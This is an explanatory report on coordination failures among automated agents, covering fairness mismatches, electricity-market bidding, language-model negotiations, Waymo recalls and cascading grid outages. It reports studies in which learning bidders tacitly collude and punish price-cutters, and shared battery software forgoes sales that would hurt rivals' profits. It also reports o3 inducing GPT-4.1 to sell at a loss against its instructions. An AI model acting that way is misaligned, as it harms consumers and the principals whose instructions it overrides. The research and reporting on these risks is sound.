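In the coin game, some programs treated a partner's use of a different fairness principle as cheating and punished it. The researchers then gave each program a list of acceptable principles. When a program detected that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again from its own list. Coordination then failed only when the two lists had no principle in common.

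But a microgrid flexible enough to accept either schedule gets only $20 whenever its partner insists on equal savings. Each owner therefore wants its software to be less flexible than its neighbour's, and if every owner makes its software less flexible, the lists shrink until they no longer overlap.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that agents developed independently are more likely to clash, and compares them to people who grew up in different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers by Western university students were usually between 42% and 48% of the money, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Companies could agree on a common rule in advance, but every rule favours someone, so they would have to bargain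 over which one to choose. Agreement should be easier early on, while nobody knows whose agents the rule will favour.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

In some markets, agents learn to cooperate at their customers' expense. In tacit collusion, competing firms keep prices high without agreeing to. For example, two generators can each supply 100 megawatts at a cost of $25 per megawatt-hour, and demand is 100 megawatts. If both ask for $40 and share the sales, each earns $750 an hour. A generator that asks for $39 instead sells all 100 megawatts and earns $1,400. But if its rival asks for only $25 in the next hour, the first generator earns nothing, losing $750 to gain $650. An owner who expects this response will leave the price at $40.

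Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether learning programs would discover this for themselves. Four simulated generators sold power over a small network for 100,000 rounds. After each round, a program saw its own sales and profit and the price at each point on the network, but not its rivals' offers. The researchers compared prices with the competitive level, meaning the price if every generator asked for its true cost. The markup is

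(observed price − competitive price) / competitive price.

Across 18 combinations of demand, costs and line limits, prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level when the lines had ample capacity. They were much higher when the lines could fill up, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs.

A generator can charge more when full transmission lines keep its rivals' power out, so a high price does not prove collusion. The researchers therefore chose three suspicious cases and, in each, forced one generator to pursue its own short-term profit. In two cases, rivals lowered their offers until the deviation was no longer profitable, then raised them again. In the third, no rival punished the deviation, so the high price probably came from ordinary market power. When the researchers took away most of the bidding programs' memory and foresight, the punishment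 disappeared from the first two cases but offers did not consistently fall, so part of the markup there would have existed without collusion.

The study shows that collusion is possible but provides less evidence of how common it would be. The researchers adapted a network designed to allow strong collusion, and their training method used information from the whole market, which real rivals would not share.

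There is also evidence from a working market. Battery owners in Australia commonly leave their bidding to an outside company's software, and two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, tested whether each battery's bids maximised

its owner's profit + λ × the profits of rival owners' batteries on the same software.

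λ measures how much weight a battery's bids give to rivals' profits, from 0 for independent competitors to 1 for full weight. Eschenbaum recalculated the market's results with altered bids to see what each battery had given up. During the evening peak, λ was close to 1 when a supplier ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of rivals using the same software. Below 30%, there was no sign of this. Eschenbaum also tried 500 comparison groups of batteries on other software, and none explained the bids as well.

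The median effect on the price was $1.28 per megawatt-hour and the average was $2.70, which would cost consumers about $5.5 million a year. This is small for a market of that size, and the estimate assumes that all other bids would have stayed the same. The test also does not show how the software produces these bids or whether anyone intended them. Still, the finding is worrying because the same supplier's software was bidding for both sides, so it did not need to learn to predict a rival's behavior.

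### When language models negotiate

Experiments with language models show how agents bargain when nobody has programmed them with an equilibrium strategy. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods between five models, all now old. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. When some price suited both sides, the models reached a deal in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and its role. In a third of the negotiations, covered in the last column of the table, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal.

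| | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Sold at a loss when no good deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded fast enough to complete 96% of its worthwhile sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals and got the smallest share. Most of the loss-making sales were made to o3. When no good deal existed, o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5% of cases, although GPT-4.1's instructions explicitly prohibited it.

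Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and the delay cost between 21% and 34% of the gains. Liang and Xu chose the cost of each round as a stress test, so the loss would vary in practice. Microgrids settling tomorrow's trades would have more time for extra rounds than cars approaching a gap in traffic.

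The least capable models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. The split of the surplus also depended on the developer. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27% when selling to other companies' models. An owner could therefore lose money every day by choosing a model from the wrong developer, even if it scores well on other tests.

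These high agreement rates are compatible with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which limits what agents can achieve when each bargains to get the most for itself. A model that concedes more than it has to will reach more agreements, but on worse terms for its owner.

Knowing what the other side wants may not be enough to get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models information about their partners' preferences. The models represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers influenced the final terms more than the parties' priorities did.

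### Auctions, repetition and inspection

With more traders, a market can give up a smaller share of the gains from trade to get honest bids. In a simplified version of an auction that the economist Preston McAfee proposed in 1992, four buyers value a unit of energy at 28, 25, 21 and 16 cents, and four sellers have costs of 11, 14, 18 and 23. The best three pairs could trade profitably. The auctioneer drops the third pair and uses their bids as the prices, so the buyers in the first two pairs pay 21 cents and the sellers receive 18. These traders cannot get a better price by lying, because the excluded pair's bids set it. The market loses 3 cents of the 31 cents in possible gains, and the auctioneer keeps 6 cents.

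This auction would drop the only trade if there were one buyer and one seller, but with hundreds of traders the loss would hardly matter. However, the guarantee applies only to traders with one unit each, and a large battery has many units. Full power lines can also split a large market into small ones, where Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found the highest markups.

Posting a fixed price is simpler still because it removes the bargaining altogether, and it gives up little. In the example where cost and value range from 0 to 1, a fixed price of 1/2 captures 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the best negotiation. But Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) prove in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* that the conflict between honesty and efficiency returns when the parties trade several units.

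A grid operator could also make participation compulsory. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe earlier designs that achieve efficient trade without a subsidy but leave some parties expecting to lose. An operator could require owners to accept such a design as a condition of connecting to the grid, though it would have to explain to those who expect to lose why they should pay for their neighbours' gains.

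Microgrids that trade every day have another safeguard, since they can check each other's claims against later behaviour. If a buyer says it can get power for 17 cents, then pays the utility 25 when the talks fail, a seller that finds out will be harder to fool the next day. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that repetition can also reward stubbornness. By refusing to pay 13 cents today, the buyer in the original trade gives up $8. If this brings the price down to 11 cents, it gains an extra $2 a day and recovers the $8 in four days. Repeated dealing also sustains collusion, because generators can punish a rival only if they meet again.

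Verification helps most when there is a document to check. A buyer with a genuine 17-cent tariff would want to prove it, so the seller can assume that a buyer without proof pays more. The buyer with the next-best tariff then has a reason to prove that, and so on until nearly everyone has disclosed. A battery's owner would find it harder to prove how much they will need the power this evening, and may not want others to know. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make disclosure depend on what the other side commits to. According to Clifton, such agents always have an efficient equilibrium available, but they would still have to settle on it.

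Clifton (2020) notes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that transparency can also encourage dangerous commitments, since these work only if the other side sees them. In July 2025, Australia's electricity market began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region were holding. Eschenbaum found that batteries then responded better to shortages, but the bids of rivals using the same software also moved together more closely.

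Regulators who monitor these markets usually look at who owns the generators and batteries. In the intervals where Eschenbaum detected the problem, an average of 2.2 separate owners had batteries that bid near the market price and used the same software. A regulator counting owners would have treated them as independent. Tracking each software supplier's share would be an easy improvement, although a 30% threshold from one market is weak evidence for a legal limit. Bad deals between language models are easier to catch. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking that each contract is profitable before an agent can accept it. This would prevent agreements that lose money, but not profitable ones with poor terms.

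## What happens on roads when intentions are misread

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car was driving itself along El Camino Real, a wide road in Mountain View, California. Before turning right, it had moved to the right-hand edge of its lane, as human drivers do there to let others pass. Sandbags near a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped, waited for some vehicles to go by, and edged back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 miles per hour. It hit the side of a bus travelling at 15 miles per hour. According to *Scenes from the streets* (2016), by Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), the car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it.

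Google filed an accident report with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nobody was hurt, and the report does not address fault, according to CBS News' *Google self-driving car hits public bus in California*. The test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and could have taken the wheel, but also expected the bus to slow down or stop. Google accepted some responsibility because the collision would not have happened if its car had stayed where it was.

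A misread intention caused the collision. Google described the encounter as an example of the negotiation that goes on in normal driving, but there is little evidence that the bus driver knew a negotiation was under way. A car creeping out at 2 miles per hour is easy to miss, and Google could only speculate that the bus driver had assumed it would stay put. The human supervisor did not intervene, having assumed, like the software, that the bus would yield.

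Google then changed the software to assign buses and other large vehicles a lower chance of yielding than cars. Forecasts can be right on average but wrong about buses. Suppose that 5% of cars and 20% of buses approaching from behind don't yield, and that one vehicle in 20 is a bus. Overall, 5.75% of vehicles don't yield. At the narrow gap, pulling out is worthwhile if the chance that the other vehicle won't yield is below about 9.5%, so software that used the overall figure would pull out in front of every bus.

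### School buses that seemed to want to leave

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting "the intended behavior of other agents". Some of its cars then began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

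Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus, which was actually waiting for children, and drove on to clear the way.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a school bus that still had its stop arm out. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Part of the fix was a rule that overrides the faulty inference, so that the cars put staying still for a school bus with flashing lights ahead of clearing the way.

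In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's correction had failed, because most of the school bus violations under review happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The later violations could have a different cause.

Software can mispredict a vehicle's motion without misreading an intention. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes how Waymo's software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that sat at an angle to the truck pulling it. A towed vehicle has no intention of its own, so the software needed a better model of how such vehicles move.

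### Directions from a police officer

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole driverless fleet. One recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Cars running software that predates a 17 September update might stop for an officer's signal but not stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news item based on NHTSA's notice.

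The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before filing the recall.

If that is what went wrong, the car interpreted the officer's signal correctly at first and then wrongly discarded that information. Under Bayes' rule, an observation changes an estimate only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. A passing truck is equally likely to hide the officer whether the officer wants the car to wait or to go, so losing sight of the officer should not change the estimate. The officer might wave the car on while hidden, which is a reason to become less certain over time, but waiting delays the car by a few seconds and going could cause a crash. The published descriptions do not explain why the software made the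 car move.

Fixed rules are of limited help when an officer is directing traffic, because the officer is there to suspend them. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that driving involves social behaviour as well as following rules. A car may have to decide what to do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer sends it towards a road it is not allowed to use.

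The other recall concerned Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes. There were eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without any collisions or injuries, according to Rivers. These look more like failures to recognise that a rule applied than misread intentions, since a lane closure doesn't depend on what anyone intends to do.

The next day, police were using a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back the traffic behind them, and a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past. Hogan recalls being confused the first time by one of these roadblocks, but still guessing that the officers wanted everyone to stay behind. The Waymo seems to have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide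 while it worked on a fix.

### Three robotaxis on a narrow street

The standoff that pedestrians filmed in October 2026 looks much like the narrow gap. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, places it in Austin, on a small street with parked cars on both sides. A Waymo and a Zoox met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck with them. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab tried to make room by reversing but went back and forth without ending the deadlock.

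There is little evidence that the standoff was a failed bargain, though that is the most natural explanation. Herger, who shared the video, reported only that the three cars faced off. Video of the cars' movements can't show what each car's software predicted or whether one of them had stopped to wait for instructions from a human. If the Cybercab was reversing for the Waymo, those two may have had compatible intentions. On a narrow street, two cars can settle who goes first and still be stuck because a third is in the way.

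快科技 blames the companies' separate algorithms, which cannot negotiate priority with one another. That would make a deadlock harder to resolve, but it cannot fully explain such standoffs, since the 2024 video mentioned earlier showed two Waymos each trying to yield to the other. Two cars from the same company can deadlock because they are too alike, as copies of the same program can in simulations.

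A second Austin standoff had a clearer beginning. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes how a Waymo made an ordinary driving error, turning right into the wrong lane and leaving the Cybercab stuck.

Two incidents are too few to estimate how often rival robotaxis get stuck, but there is reason to expect more as fleets grow. The number of meetings between two companies' cars grows roughly with the product of their fleet sizes, so doubling both fleets in the same area would lead to about four times as many meetings. Waymo had about 250 cars in Austin at the time, according to 快科技, and Tesla had opened its Cybercab service there to the public only in September.

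### When every car asks for help

Software that is too uncertain to act on its estimate needs a fallback, such as stopping or asking a human. Waymo's fallback could not keep up when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power outage one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

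This was an overloaded fallback. The cars had a rule for dark signals, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that they misread other drivers. Some may have requested help because they could not predict who would go next at a crowded intersection, but Waymo did not say what they needed confirmed, how many requests there were, or how long the delays lasted.

Queueing theory explains how a fallback that usually works can fail so suddenly. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, staff answer them at an average rate μ, and the average time from request to answer is

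1 / (μ − λ).

Suppose that the staff can answer 10 requests a minute.

| Requests per minute | Average time to get an answer |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 seconds |
| 9 | 1 minute |
| 9.9 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Keeps growing |

At 15 requests a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. Cars that stop in traffic can also create confusing situations for the cars behind them, which then send their own requests.

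In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith remarks on pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If car A is blocking B and B is blocking C, answering C's request first achieves nothing. Waymo's staff would have to free the cars in the right order, which Smith thinks may be difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent. Although Waymo's cars have a common owner, they seem to have blocked one another that day much as competing companies' cars would.

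Smith initially offered three explanations, explicitly as speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connections, they might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last explanation best, although even a well-managed queue would have grown if there were too few staff.

Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a lane of traffic is safe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard, so that stopping wherever the car is would not always count.

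Waymo designed its confirmation checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo responded to the blackout by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but the cars will act on some judgements that a person would previously have checked. It won't help when something other than a power cut confuses the whole fleet. A fallback needs enough capacity for a day when most of the cars need it, which may be many times its normal load.

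### Fire engines and ambulances

A car that stops to wait for help may be safe for its passenger while blocking an ambulance. In July 2026, NHTSA warned the industry that automated vehicles are a danger to the public if they can't interact safely with first responders. It called companies to meetings by the end of the month to present solutions. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that emergency service leaders in cities including San Francisco and Austin had told regulators that driverless cars, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding". The leaders described cars that froze on active roads and cars that failed to understand basic safety markers.

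These complaints probably have more than one cause. A frozen car suggests a fallback that leaves it in a bad place, while a car that drives into an emergency scene has wrongly inferred what the people there want. Determining which is more common would require more detail about individual cases.

Correcting one kind of mistake can make the opposite mistake more likely. Fire engines and school buses are both large vehicles with flashing lights, but a car should get out of the way of a fire engine trying to pass and stay still for a school bus letting children off. Software that moves the car too readily will pass school buses, as Waymo's did in 2025, while software that keeps it still too often will block fire engines.

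Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars by the time of the blackout. The training is useful, but it also moves some of the work from the company to the public. Smith argues that emergency workers in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the development of driverless cars.

### How common are these failures?

People film standoffs and report collisions, but they rarely record a robotaxi yielding normally, so the number of incidents has to be compared with the distance the cars travel.

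The 12 school bus citations fell between 25 September and 14 November 2025. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about 2 million miles a week, according to Brady (2025), so its cars drove about 15 million miles in that time and received one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The true number of violations was probably higher, since police do not see every one, and NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been earlier incidents of the same kind. Most miles also do not include a stopped school bus, so the chance of a violation at each bus was much greater than the per-mile rate suggests.

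Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and had driven more than 220 million by the end of March 2026. Over nearly the same period, the company reported the 78 serious crashes mentioned earlier, or roughly one for every 1.5 million miles. Most of these crashes seem to have been other drivers' fault.

This rate cannot be compared directly with one for human drivers, because definitions of a serious crash vary and people do not report all their crashes. Waymo tries to account for such differences in its own comparisons. Its latest claim, which Rivers repeats, is that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would over the same distance.

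The comparisons come from a company with an interest in the result, but Brady notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. This evidence is strong enough to outweigh a few memorable failures. It does not cover Tesla or Zoox, whose cars may be better or worse.

Even an accurate crash rate would leave out much of the harm described here. The blackout could have delayed fire engines all evening without causing a single crash. An average also doesn't show how closely robotaxis' failures are linked. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas one software release put the faulty school bus predictions in 3,067 cars. Shared software also makes mistakes much faster to fix than they would be in human drivers, who can't all be updated at once. Waymo corrected every car in less than two weeks.

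### What incident reports leave out

An official report may contain little about a misread intention, as a crash in Austin in May 2026 shows. Police officers were directing traffic at an intersection when a Waymo stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and drove in. An officer had directed another car into the intersection, and the two cars collided as the Waymo slowed to yield. Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives the Waymo's speed (8 miles per hour), the weather, the damage, and whether the airbags inflated.

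It does not give the software's estimate of what the officers wanted. The Waymo may have taken a gesture for permission to go, failed to detect the officers, or detected them but treated the intersection as an ordinary stop. Each error would need a different fix. It is also unclear whether this collision led to the November recall.

Suppose two cars pull out in front of buses and get hit. The crash reports could be identical even if one car's software had estimated a 2% chance that the bus would keep going and the other's had estimated 30%. The first company should check its predictions, although it may just have been unlucky. The second company's prediction was reasonable, but its car took far too great a risk.

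Even if every crash report included the estimate, the reports alone would not show whether a company's predictions were calibrated. When a prediction is wrong, somebody usually brakes in time and there is no report, so checking the predictions also requires records of ordinary encounters.

Some reports are more informative. The 2016 accounts describe what the software and the test driver predicted the bus would do, and the school bus recall traces the fault to a specific change in the prediction method. Smith wants Waymo to explain what happened and why after each such failure, and to say what it does not yet know. A regulator could go further and require companies to submit the software's estimates for the last few seconds before a collision, along with a sample of similar encounters that ended safely.

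## What happens on power grids when responses are not anticipated

The danger on a power grid is a synchronised response, in which many devices react to the same signal in the same way at the same moment. A car at the narrow gap gets into trouble by misjudging one other car, but a single device on a grid is often easy to predict, since everyone knows that every charger on a line is set to run when power is cheap.

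The grid events described here involve fixed controls and protection settings, not AI agents inferring one another's intentions. Independent owners had installed equipment that behaved reasonably on its own, but nobody had properly worked out how it would behave together.

### A thousand chargers on an idle line

Suppose a line has 5 megawatts to spare, and 1,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each detect the spare capacity. If they all start, they draw 7 megawatts and overload the line. If they all then detect the overload and stop, the capacity is free again and the cycle repeats. Predicting what the others will do doesn't help, because if every charger predicted an overload and stayed off, the capacity would go unused, like the freeway that drivers avoided.

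Now suppose each charger starts with probability p, independently of the rest. With N chargers of power P, the expected load is NPp and its standard deviation is

P √(Np(1 − p)).

If p is 0.6, the expected load is 4.2 megawatts, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 megawatts. An overload would need a load more than seven standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen. Because the choices of 1,000 chargers largely average out, random choice works far better here than at the narrow gap, where it usually left both cars waiting.

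However, somebody has to choose p, and the right value depends on how many chargers there are. If the street gains 300 more and every charger still uses 0.6, the expected load is 5.46 megawatts. The chargers must also choose independently. Suppose ten manufacturers each supply 100 chargers, and all the chargers from one manufacturer generate the same random number. The expected load is still 4.2 megawatts, but there is now a 17% chance of an overload.

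### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

A grid's frequency falls when there is a shortage of power and rises when there is a surplus. According to Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, German requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 meant that solar panels and other generators on low-voltage lines had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This is sensible for one small generator, because switching off reduces the surplus. Solar power was also a negligible part of the supply at the time.

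*Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), describes a study that found that by 2011 about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity could shut down at once on a sunny day. The reserve for the whole connected European grid could cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts. A modest surplus of power could therefore have turned into a severe shortage, and possibly a blackout, but engineers identified the danger before that happened.

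Droop control avoids this problem because each generator changes its output gradually. The German government's ordinance *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012) applied the same principle to solar panels. It required grid companies to reprogram older inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Inverters that could not do this were given different cut-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51 Hz, spread evenly across the affected capacity.

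If all 9 gigawatts had used staggered cut-offs, each of the 16 permitted values would have covered about 0.56 gigawatts. The losses would have exceeded the 3-gigawatt reserve only if the frequency had reached 50.5 Hz. It probably would not have risen that far, because each group that switched off would have reduced the surplus.

The repair was slow. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum for grid engineering, counted about 315,000 systems that needed changes, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. Most needed a technician's visit, whereas Waymo could update its whole fleet within two weeks. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that work on about 90,000 medium-sized systems missed its May 2014 deadline because so many owners, installers, manufacturers and grid companies had to take part.

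A second shared threshold, at 49.5 Hz, was arguably worse. Wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would have disconnected if the frequency had fallen that low. The grid would already have been short of power, so even the first disconnection would have deepened the shortage. The government extended the ordinance to cover about 21,000 of these plants.

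### Data centres that counted to three

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, causing a short circuit. Equipment on the line disconnected it, then tried to restore it three times from each end. The fault was still there each time, so the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres.

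The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains why the data centres disconnected. Their own controls, not a utility, had moved them to backup power, as designed. Many of these controls count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, disconnect the data centre until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours.

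Both rules were reasonable, since most short circuits on power lines are brief enough to make a retry worthwhile, and repeated dips are a good reason for a data centre to protect its computers. But the retries triggered the counters. Waiting somewhat more than a minute between each pair of attempts would have kept the count at two, though customers might then wait longer for power after an ordinary fault. NERC recommends that utilities consider such loads when they set the timing.

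The grid coped easily this time. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, compared with the normal 60 Hz, and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators switched off equipment that had been supporting the voltage.

A larger event two years later was more worrying because some data centres reacted to the response of others as well as to the original fault. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another Virginia line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to switch as well. Both figures are preliminary and come from the local utility, Dominion. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, demand across the region fell by about 3,800 megawatts in all. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes.

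For a data centre's owner, such an event is a success because the computers keep running. Power Magazine points out that the data centre's own log does not record the effect on the grid as a problem. This helps explain why the pattern could recur without any owner seeing a need to change the settings.

### The Iberian blackout

In Spain and Portugal, the reactions grew until the grid collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the grid operators' association ENTSO-E, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

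Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth on the lines without delivering useful energy. Generators that absorb it lower the voltage. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. For example, suppose a solar farm absorbs 20 units of reactive power when producing 100 megawatts. If its output falls to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high.

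The grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the blackout. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. According to the panel's findings, as summarised in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts from 12:32, so they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose further. Generators then began to disconnect to avoid damage.

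| Time | Generation lost | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Five provinces |

Each loss removed more absorption and pushed the voltage higher for the remaining generators. A cascade dies out if each wave is sufficiently smaller than the last. In Virginia in 2026, the second wave was about a third the size of the first, but in Spain each wave was larger than the last. By 12:33:21, the peninsula had lost its ordinary lines to France and Morocco. Emergency systems cut off customers as designed, but their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers does not fix high voltage and can raise it further.

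The panel found several contributing causes rather than a single one. Some plants disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Spain allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that level. Rooftop solar systems also shut off as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. Devices that could have absorbed more reactive power were available, but staff had to switch them on by hand.

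The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, which heavy spinning generators provide and which slows changes in frequency. Commentators had blamed the blackout on too little inertia. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects another explanation, that there was simply too much renewable energy. Renewable plants could have helped to control the voltage, but the rules did not require them to.

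Responsibility is still in dispute, and the panel did not assign any. UKERC, citing the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, says that some of the thermal power stations engaged to control the voltage appear to have underperformed, perhaps critically. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa funded, focuses more on how the grid was run. It notes that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled than on any other day in 2025, and that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning.

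Both accounts could be partly right. The panel confirmed that several large conventional generators had met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and it found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. EPRI says it is unclear whether Spain had met its own requirement for a minimum number of conventional generators. The panel could not explain why small wind and solar plants totalling 208 megawatts had reduced their output or disconnected in the final minute, and some such details may never be known.

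### Simulated agents chasing the cheapest hour

None of the equipment in these events was acting strategically. Simulations give some idea of what might happen when every household has software acting in that household's interest.

*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) models a German village whose 99 homes and small businesses share one transformer. In the main case, 30% had an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels. The table shows the results for a winter week.

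| How the devices operate | Peak load on the transformer | Hours overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| All cars start at 6 p.m. or on later arrival | 138% | 4.25 |
| Each car has its own random start time | 79% | 0 |
| Each device minimises its own cost | 253% | 7 |
| One controller minimises the total cost | 102% | 12.75 |
| One controller minimises the peak | 38% | 0 |

The load reached 253% because selfish optimisation switched on nearly everything at once. Thirty cars charging at 11 kilowatts and 30 heat pumps running at 8 draw 570 kilowatts, which is 228% of the transformer's capacity, before counting lights and other household use. The cheap period lasted several hours, but every program picked the same cheapest quarter-hours within it.

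Learning from experience would not necessarily fix this. The price came from a national market and did not rise when the village transformer was overloaded, so no household could have learned from its bill that it was contributing to the overload. Hein and colleagues also added a grid fee that varied with the time of day. The peak then occurred in the low-fee hours after midnight in 99 of 104 simulated weeks, and it was always at least 89.8% as high as before.

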